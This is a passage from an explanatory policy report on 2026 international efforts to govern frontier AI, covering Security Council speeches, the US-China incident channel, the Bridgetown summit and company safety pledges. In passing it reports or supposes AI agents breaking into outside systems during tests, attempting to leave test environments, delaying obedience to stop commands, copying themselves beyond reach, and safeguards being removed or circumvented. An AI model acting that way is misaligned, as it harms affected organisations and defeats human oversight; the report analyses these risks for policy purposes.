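The omissions from the company heads' speeches are more suspicious. The day after the meeting, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for a slower pace but asked governments for much more. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. He wants governments to require companies to get a licence before they develop or release a system, and to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wants them to halt work on recursive self-improvement and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets. News reports of the speeches mention none of these measures. Amodei's June proposal comes close to a licence for release, but he apparently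 did not repeat it to the Council.

A request can be self-interested and still be right. A developer that wants to spend six more months on safety, but fears a rival will overtake it in that time, has a selfish reason to want a rule for everyone, and the public would benefit from that rule too. Incident reports would also embarrass OpenAI and Anthropic more than most of their competitors, at least judging by the 2026 record. Suspicion of the companies' motives is strongest where they do not specify the consequences of failure, but a legislator could adopt their proposals and add penalties.

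Delangue has interests too. His company runs a platform on which developers share open models, so it gains from the remedy he recommended.

### What the governments said

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that its role should be helping countries share best practices and build capacity at home, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme". He had taken this position for at least a year. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of the 2025 debate, reports that he told the Council the UN would not dictate American AI policy. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

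China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global framework with the UN as the main channel, more open-source cooperation and greater influence for developing countries. He also called for technology companies to submit to public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He criticised exclusive "small circles" of states that force others to take sides. According to a Xinhua text in Chinese, he said these circles hold back smaller countries and split technical standards, which makes systems incompatible and the world less secure. He described the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental body of its kind.

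China's reasons match its interests. Chinese companies offer many open models, and American restrictions on advanced chips are an obvious example of the exclusive policies Fu had in mind. But China also has domestic rules on algorithms and training data, so its support for regulation isn't only for foreign audiences. It is unclear from the reports of Fu's speech whether China would let foreign inspectors test Chinese models.

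Barrot said that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people can understand, assess and control the risks, and that states should write common rules within the UN. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued that the world could gain AI's full benefits only with proper regulation. He also said that preventing a catastrophe could not be left to companies, according to WAM (2026). Britain intends to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

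Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that humans must control AI, but said each state should decide on the controls itself. He wanted international talks to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. This would let any government block a common rule, and would leave company heads out of the negotiations.

The Council's ten elected members have less power but more reason to want common rules, since most of them host no frontier developer. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told members not to wait for a collapse before organising collective defences. He considered any technology that affects war and sovereignty a matter for the Council, but warned against both too much and too little regulation. Pakistan focused on nuclear weapons when the Council returned to technology and conflict on 24 November. Its representative said that humans must decide on their use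 and that states must never use AI to target nuclear command systems, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so its proposal would restrain its own armed forces as well as India's.

### The American argument against global rules

Kratsios and Trump argued that regulation should stay national. Kratsios said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and both said that governments should build expertise at home. They also argued that global regulation would slow progress, that the United States must keep its lead over China, and that the country was already looking after safety.

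The first premise is true in the sense that a regulator needs some knowledge of what it regulates, but governments don't have to understand how AI works inside before regulating it. They approved many medicines before scientists knew how they worked, because trials had shown their effects. Developers don't fully understand their own models either, so requiring such understanding would also be a reason not to build them. That is roughly the position of Barrot, who started from the same lack of understanding and reached the opposite conclusion to Kratsios. Kratsios's premise is an argument against detailed rules, since a test that governments fix in a treaty today may be useless in two years, but not against incident reports, which are one way for governments to learn.

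International rules depend on national expertise, but even the best AI experts in the world would not have given Australia authority over how an American company trains its agents. The OpenAI agent entered the Australian site in June, and Albanese disclosed the intrusion in September. An agreed reporting deadline would have helped Australia more than advice on best practices. Bengio told the Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone.

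The warning about bureaucracy is plausible for a large agency that would have to approve each model. It is weaker against Amodei's narrow agreements, which might need little more than a text and a contact point in each government. Kratsios's reply is that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Such drift does happen at the UN, where the Global Digital Compact led to a panel and a dialogue within a year. In the Security Council, however, the United States can veto any binding step, so it could accept a narrow agreement without losing control of what comes next.

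Competition with China is the most serious part of the argument. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and promised to keep that lead. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the lead would shrink and the world might be no safer. This is a good reason to reject a rule that binds only American companies, but not one that binds both countries, provided each can verify that the other complies. According to Arab News, Altman reminded the Council that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. The disagreement therefore depends largely on verification. Someone who expects China to cheat undetected will prefer no agreement, while someone who trusts the inspections may prefer a mutual slowdown even to a large lead.

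Kratsios said the United States had acted to ensure that AI development was safe and responsible. Trump said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Six days after the meeting, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Neither these statements nor the accord gives other countries a right to information or a say in what counts as safe.

### What the Council could do in law

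Resolution 1540 is the closest precedent for a Council decision that reaches private companies. The Council adopted it in April 2004, after investigators exposed a network around the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan that sold nuclear technology. The resolution required every state to pass and enforce laws against private actors making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, rather than addressing the smugglers directly. States also had to secure dangerous materials, control exports and report their progress to a committee of the Council. The committee still exists, and Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that Fu spoke at a Council briefing on it in March.

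The resolution already covers a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, because it applies regardless of the tools he uses. But it does not require the chatbot's developer to test for such misuse.

A similar resolution on AI could begin by finding that the loss of control over AI agents threatens international peace. The Council could then require every state to make developers on its territory report serious incidents within 72 hours, and could set up a committee to receive the information. OpenAI would probably still have no duty to report until Congress passed a law.

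Resolution 1540 is an imperfect precedent because it suppresses an illegal trade by people and organisations acting without a state's lawful authority, whereas a resolution on AI would have to regulate frontier developers that operate openly and legally. Some governments also objected in 2004 that the Security Council's fifteen members were making law for everyone else, and they would have more reason to object to rules for an industry they hoped to build up.

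A resolution on frontier AI would also face more political opposition than the 2004 resolution did. The five permanent members had nuclear weapons in 2004 and shared an interest in keeping them from private groups, so that resolution put little burden on them. One on frontier AI would mainly burden companies in the United States and China. The American position in September makes a veto of any global regulatory scheme very likely, and Russia's insistence on national controls suggests it might vote the same way. A duty to notify other states of incidents has better prospects because it would leave regulation to each government.

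Council members have struggled to agree even on weaker texts. On 31 December 2025, only four of the fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the statement's careful wording reflected divisions over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) notes that in September 2026, members reportedly had tense talks over references to new technology in a statement on terrorism. Such a statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members.

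### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two main host states, made more progress with each other than in the Council. Before Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

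On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Trump had made "superintelligence" the official American term for AI that week, RMF24 explains, so the American name does not imply that the talks are only about machines far more intelligent than people.

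An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the United States. A quick message could explain what had happened and help them stop the agent. But China might not believe it, because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Agent traces of the type Delangue wants companies to share might help if experts on both sides could examine them.

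The channel also depends on companies telling their own governments, because the United States cannot warn China about an escape that a developer has not reported. The arrangement would work much better if companies had a legal duty to report to their governments, but it does not impose one. A notification system by itself also does not limit what either country may build.

The agreement has not ended the dispute over technology. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that, in the Council's November debate, Fu again warned against stretching the idea of national security, putting up technological barriers and stirring up confrontation between blocs. He was clearly referring to the United States, though he did not name it. Two governments can warn each other about accidents while still competing, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline during the Cold War. Countries outside the arrangement,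 such as Australia, would still depend on the developer or its government to tell them about an accident.

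## The Bridgetown summit and the proposed risk management framework

On 23 November 2026, the UN and the government of Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. As hosts, Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley called for a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework", a common basis for countries to assess and manage the dangers of AI. States did not adopt the proposal, and no government or company has to act on it.

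### How the summit came about

On 16 September, two days after Volker Türk sent his open letter, Guterres listed loss of control of AI among existential threats and said that a summit would need time to prepare. He also urged AI competitors to cooperate because the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). He had not used the word "existential" in his Geneva speech in July.

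His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The UN's preview of the summit, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), describes these as 135 leaders with "concerns over AI". Gill had said only that they mentioned AI, "including its risks", so the count may include leaders who mainly praised it.

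In Barbados, Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) reported the plan on 31 October, giving the public about three weeks' notice. Gill said that countries exposed to global problems should help shape the decisions about them, and that the debate on AI safety too often centres on the countries with the most advanced systems. He also wanted a broader view of risk, since AI can do harm wherever people use it without adequate safeguards. This is true, but it moves the subject from extinction to more local harms, such as the danger to patients if a Bridgetown hospital relied on a faulty diagnostic program.

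At the summit, Guterres said that leading AI developers fear existential risk (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Türk had similarly attributed the fear to people in the industry. Guterres said the world had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously (Radio Generation, *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). He spoke most strongly about power, saying that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people (UN report, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Such a transfer would be existential in the strict sense only if it permanently took away humanity's control over its future. Guterres evidently thinks people can still respond, since he proposed a deep reform of global institutions.

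### Who attended and who issued the call

The organisers expected calls to action and pledges but no negotiated agreement between states, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says that the summit issued a "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", which could suggest that the participants had adopted it. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* more precisely describes the closing declaration as a political appeal by the hosts, without firm promises of money. It was still unclear which states would formally support it.

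In the Call to Action, the hosts urged governments, businesses, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reports no other request to companies. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion for his proposed Global Fund, but the declaration names no donors.

The UN's preview gave a figure of about 150 participants, some online, while Berliner Zeitung, also citing the UN, reported more than 250. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, whose own call for control of frontier AI had been signed by 32 states and the European Commission. A minister of state from the United Arab Emirates took part, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), and the UN's scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's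 president, Brad Smith, sent video messages.

The United States was due to send a senior diplomat and the organisers expected Chinese experts, so neither of the two main host states had planned a boycott, but their delegations were modest. News reports of the day quote no American or Chinese official, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The reports also name no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, although the preview had promised leaders from the AI industry. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had spoken to the Security Council two months earlier.

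### Talks or a finished framework within a year

Press accounts of the timetable differ because Guterres apparently made the request in two forms. Speaking to reporters at the close, he called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework. In a sentence quoted by AFP, he asked them to develop one within the next year, with independent and credible oversight. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* has this sentence in Romanian, and HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* paraphrases it in English. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* uses "by next year", which is probably a loose version of the same words.

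The two requests are compatible, since states could begin now and finish by November 2027. But a government that wants to do little will prefer the first request, because it could comply by attending one meeting.

Gill named three meetings in 2027 where governments could take up the idea: the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. If the year runs from 23 November, it will end before the G20 summit. The G20 also excludes most countries, while Guterres wants a framework that includes all of them. The first Global Dialogue ended with a co-chairs' summary, not a negotiated text. Someone would have to write a draft between these meetings, and nobody seems to be responsible for that yet.

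The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent for the framework, although a framework that bans nothing should be easier to negotiate. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the talks only until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. Military AI was not on the summit's agenda, but Guterres again called for a ban on autonomous weapons while he was there.

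### What developers would have to supply

In his opening speech, Guterres listed comparable assessments, common terminology, lessons from serious incidents and the capacity to test AI locally as parts of the framework. These would mainly help governments. In his closing remarks, he also asked for basic transparency requirements and for independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, which would affect companies more directly. He did not say what a developer would have to hand over, so one can only infer it from the purpose of each part.

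Assessments are comparable only if testers in different countries examine the same version of a model under the same conditions. The developer would presumably have to give them access, or at least publish its own results and test conditions. These conditions include which tools the model could use and whether its safeguards were on, and they can determine the result. For example, a model that refuses every request to attack a computer may carry out such attacks well once someone removes its training to refuse, which a person who stole the model could do.

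Common terms would require the least from developers, who would probably have to sort their own records by agreed definitions. If an agent ignores a stop command for 40 seconds and then obeys, one company might log a software fault and another a loss of control. Under the International AI Safety Report's strict definition, this delay would not count as loss of control. Incident reports would need a wider definition, because they are meant to help people find problems while they can still correct them.

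Guterres wants more transparency about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua. Developers would then presumably have to disclose events that outsiders would not otherwise hear about, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, and they have an obvious reason to keep quiet. American aviation deals with a similar problem by letting pilots report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, usually without a penalty if they report promptly. Governments could offer AI developers the same protection for near misses, though extending it to actual break-ins would be hard to justify to the victims.

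Berliner Zeitung also reports a request that serious incidents be reported across borders. This is stricter than a request to share lessons, because a warning can't wait for months. It also requires someone in each country to receive the warning. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about two dozen countries as low-income, so most of them have no team.

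Local testing matters because a model that is safe in English may be less safe in a Caribbean creole. The UN's scientific panel published a brief on this problem the day before the summit. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said that more than 1,000 of the languages in which models do badly already have the foundations to close the gap. Testers would also need computing power, and participants in Bridgetown proposed that countries in the same region share pools of chips. A UN-supported network of 27 centres for building AI skills might be able to host some of the work.

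A developer of a closed model would probably have to let local testers try to defeat its safeguards, which companies' terms of use often forbid, and then fix the faults they find. Testers could download an open model themselves. Local testing may be the most useful part of the framework for Barbados, since it might reveal that a model gives dangerous medical advice in creole or drops its safeguards in that language. It would do less about existential risk, because local testers are unlikely to see the next frontier model while its developer is still testing whether it can be contained.

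"Independent oversight" is ambiguous, because Guterres spoke both of oversight of advanced models and of a framework backed by oversight. If the models are overseen, outsiders would check companies, and a developer would presumably have to give them access to its models, documents and test environments, much as Türk had asked. If the framework is overseen, outsiders might check only whether governments follow its recommendations, and a developer would have to meet only its own government's requirements. The reports do not say who would do the overseeing. The UN's scientific panel could hardly do it under its present mandate, because it may not make recommendations.

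### Voluntary standard or framework convention

The proposed name closely follows that of an American document. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST is not a regulator, and organisations use the framework voluntarily. It divides their work into four functions:

- *Govern*: set policies and decide who is responsible.
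- *Map*: establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- *Measure*: test the system and track the risks.
- *Manage*: decide which risks to deal with first, and act.

Organisations that follow NIST's guidance still decide how much risk to accept. NIST advises them to stop development and deployment if catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks, but a developer that disagreed could continue without breaking any NIST rule. A legislature can give such a standard some legal weight. Texas, for example, offers companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

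A framework convention, by contrast, is a treaty. The states that ratify it accept general aims, agree on definitions, exchange information and meet regularly. They usually leave the most demanding obligations to later protocols, which each state can decide whether to join. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required cooperation on research but did not limit any chemical. States agreed to cut the main chemicals that destroy ozone two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The 1992 climate convention led to a 1997 protocol with emission targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified the protocol, although it had ratified the convention.

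A framework convention on AI could define a serious incident and require each state to name a contact point for warnings. States could then add a protocol requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and perhaps another on containment during tests. The United States could join the convention but refuse both protocols, which would leave American developers with no new duty to report incidents or contain their agents.

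Gill has said that the framework Guterres wants is neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries would use it to build their own arrangements for AI safety. It would therefore be closer to NIST's model, but NIST writes for organisations that build or use AI, while Guterres is addressing states. A developer can apply NIST's guidance directly but may find little to follow in a text about how governments should organise their testing.

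A voluntary framework has a better chance of being ready within a year, though even that would be quick. NIST took about 18 months to get from its first public request for information to a published framework, and it was working for one country. Governments negotiated the climate convention in about 15 months, but it took almost two more years to enter into force.

A voluntary framework would also be easier for the United States to accept. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported that the US delegation rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but that the country signed the summit's non-binding statement. Independent oversight is the part the United States is most likely to refuse. If the drafters dropped it to get an American signature, countries would still gain common terms and test methods, but developers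 would continue to judge the safety of their own systems.

### Mottley's case for legislation

Mottley wanted more than the call she had just issued. She said that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". allAfrica reports her view that power will stay concentrated unless governments are prepared to make laws and regulations. An interviewer asked whether the developer of an AI agent that broke into a Barbadian bank should have to pay for the damage, and whether Barbados needs a "kill switch", a way to shut off a developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

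The two measures solve different problems. A kill switch would help if a model that Barbadian hospitals or ministries had bought began to malfunction, although they would lose whatever they used it for. It would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a test environment in California, because Barbados would not have bought that agent. Nor would it work on open models once people had copied them to their own computers.

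Compensation is the better answer to the attack on the bank. Barbados could pass a law that makes developers liable, and the bank could sue. If the developer had no assets in Barbados, the bank would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. American courts often enforce foreign awards of compensation, but generally not fines. The developer could still argue that the Barbadian court had no jurisdiction over it, so enforcement would depend partly on American judges, even if the Barbadian law were good.

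Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could decline to sell there instead of accepting a kill switch. A larger group of countries could bargain much better. Macron similarly proposed in his message that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets.

Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. He said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, since more than 120 states had co-sponsored the General Assembly's AI resolution in 2024. He probably meant the smaller forums outside the UN. But Mottley's complaint that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them does not depend on the exact number.

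### Microsoft's case for faster diffusion

Smith admitted that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he wanted it to spread faster, especially in the Global South. These positions are consistent if he meant that existing products should reach more people while safety research catches up with new models. Microsoft would profit from wider use because it sells AI services and the computing power to run them, but a country where hardly anyone uses AI will also have few people who can test it.

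If a government connects its tax office, hospitals and power company to AI agents before it has a response team, one fault can spread widely before anyone stops it. Gill put safety first, saying a common framework would create the trust countries need to adopt AI.

Guterres said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally and together with Smith's admission, this would mean some development should already slow down. But Guterres also said he did not want to stop innovation, and the reports mention no request to any company to pause.

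### The change of Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, just over five weeks after the summit, so almost all the work he asked for falls in his successor's first year. States had not yet chosen the successor when he spoke. He said he would advise his successor to prioritize the control of AI, but the successor is free to ignore the advice.

The selection method may favour cautious candidates, because the United States and China can each veto the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate who needs both countries' consent has little reason to campaign for independent oversight of American and Chinese companies.

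The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by resolution, so they do not depend on who is Secretary-General. The framework has no such mandate so far, and a new Secretary-General could let it lapse by not raising it again. Barbados could prevent this by proposing a resolution that starts the talks and names someone to lead them. The states that signed the Norwegian and Finnish call would be natural co-sponsors. The Assembly could adopt the resolution despite American objections, as it did with the panel's membership in February.

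## Summit declarations and the pledges companies signed

The Call to Action in Bridgetown was only an appeal by its hosts, but many developers have signed pledges at meetings that governments held outside the UN. The strictest pledge dates from May 2024, when 16 companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its safety policy because it did not want to pause while less careful competitors carried on.

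### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, through misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention extinction. The United States and China, the two main host states, both signed, so almost three years before Türk's speech they had accepted in writing that AI could do catastrophic harm without anyone intending it.

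The Bletchley Declaration states that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" to ensure those systems are safe, through testing and other measures. It also encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. Only governments signed it, so it was an appeal to companies, and a developer could arguably satisfy it by running one round of tests and publishing its plans.

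The blogger thezvi writes in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that most of the declaration is ordinary diplomatic language and that the summit's practical work was in the companies' "responsible scaling policies". In these policies, developers state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and which safeguards they will apply if they find any. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and published policies of this kind became the basis of the pledge in Seoul six months later.

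### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, IBM, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The text has eight clauses, under which a company undertakes to:

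1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come.
3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting an unreleased model from theft.
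4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this.
6. Assign responsibilities and enough resources inside the company.
7. Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.
8. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, if they do.

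Only the fourth clause could stop a company from developing or releasing a model. Because it covers development, it could apply to a model that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it. It makes no exception for a company whose competitors do not stop.

The pledge's weakness is that the company makes every judgement the pledge depends on. For example, a company might set its threshold at the point where a model could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. If testers find that the model can do this, the company might train it to refuse, then hire people to try to get around the refusals. If they succeed in 3 attempts out of 1,000, the company has to decide whether that rate keeps the risk below the threshold, after spending perhaps several hundred million dollars on training the model. Home governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but they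 have no veto, and the commitments do not forbid a company from raising a threshold that has become inconvenient.

Several signatories have not published a framework. EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, an unofficial wiki, lists 17 signatories, including the chip company Nvidia, which joined later. As of January 2026, it recorded frameworks from 11 of them and none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu.ai or the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. A month earlier, METR counted 12 because it included Magic, an American start-up missing from the wiki's table. By either count, frameworks from a third or more of the signatories were almost a year overdue.

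Some of them may have an excuse, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that makes smaller models for office software could say that it has nothing to report. That would be an awkward claim for Mistral, which presents itself as a European rival to OpenAI. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford praised Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI for new commitments before the deadline and asked where Mistral's were. The wiki's table lists no published framework from Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company in it.

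### The Hiroshima code and the OECD

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its 11 actions include testing models before and after release, publicly reporting their capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and protecting models from theft. Its list of risks for developers to consider includes biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last risk is close to the recursive self-improvement that Türk wanted companies to limit.

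Under the G7's Hiroshima code, developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights. This sounds stricter than the Seoul promise, since it applies well before a risk becomes intolerable, but the G7 did not define "substantial" or ask companies to define it. A company can fail to keep the threshold it set under the Seoul promise, but it would be hard to show that it had broken the Hiroshima code.

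In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a scheme under which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Common questions make it easier to see which company has left something out, but the OECD does not inspect anyone's models to check the answers. The G7 updated the scheme in May 2026. Its leaders did not mention the scheme in the texts of their June summit in Évian, as Brookings notes, although executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral attended a working lunch there.

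Governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under one principle, people should be able to have a system "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is the most direct answer to loss of control in any of the older texts. Adhering governments have no legal obligation to enforce the principles, and this requirement applies only "as appropriate". It calls for the ability to stop a system but doesn't specify who must use that ability or when.

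### Extreme risk at the Paris and New Delhi summits

The Paris summit of February 2025 did not define the risk thresholds that would call for international action, although governments and companies had agreed that it would, according to TVC News. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that speakers told delegates from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The organisers had moved discussion of the first International AI Safety Report to a back room, and companies' safety frameworks were discussed in hastily arranged meetings in hotels. RUSI adds that present harms also received little attention, so the summit had not simply put them ahead of extreme risk.

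The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), like the General Assembly's resolutions, covers only civilian AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* reports that China, France and India were among the 58 signatories. The signatories called for a global dialogue on AI governance, warned against market concentration and supported an observatory for AI's energy use.

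The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* reports that Vice President JD Vance complained about "excessive regulation", but argues that the text was much too vague to deserve the complaint. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that a British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which governments took the danger seriously. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

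At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, safety was one of seven themes, which the organisers called chakras. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), which campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, titled its newsletter about the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The centre helped run a workshop on international red lines for unacceptable risks, but it was held at a side event, much as had happened in Paris. The United States signed the New Delhi statement after refusing to sign the Paris one, which suggests that American officials found little in the new text that could restrain their companies.

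### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, two weeks before the Bridgetown summit, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, mostly by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories name misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The text does not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic".

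Official copies of the Paris call differ slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results", while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves the word out. Perhaps the Canadian government published an earlier draft. The Canadian copy lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four research and civil society organisations.

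Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. Unlike the Canadian list, it includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The nine states are France and the eight countries whose leaders joined the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. The Dutch government may therefore have copied a list of participants, or Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone may have signed after the Canadian list appeared. Macron has since spoken of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, which later endorsements could explain, as the text is still open for signature.

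OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

The companies promised much more on some subjects than on others:

| Subject | What developers signed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline |
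| Outside evaluation | Commit to support independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Commit to build mechanisms that can stop a model, including in training and internal use | Covers only operations within their control |
| Safety standards | Commit, with the other signatories, to strict compliance | A national authority has to set or recognise a standard first |
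| Internal governance | Commit to "working on" a clear structure with independent oversight | No date for finishing it |
| Incidents | Commit to share information, and "recognize the value" of better reporting | No deadline for a report |
| Removal of safeguards | Acknowledge the risk | No specific act |

The promise of a shutdown mechanism is the most concrete. It applies before release, and an outsider could check it by asking the developer to stop a model during a test. But the mechanism will not help until somebody notices the model is misbehaving, and it cannot stop a copy that the model or a thief has moved to another company's computers.

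The promise on outside evaluation is weaker than it looks, because developers have to support such evaluation only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets one government institute test its models for a week before release could claim to comply without changing anything.

Governments also promised to offer employees and others confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. They recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, which would help, for example, a Barbadian bank that had to sue an American developer. Governments and companies also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

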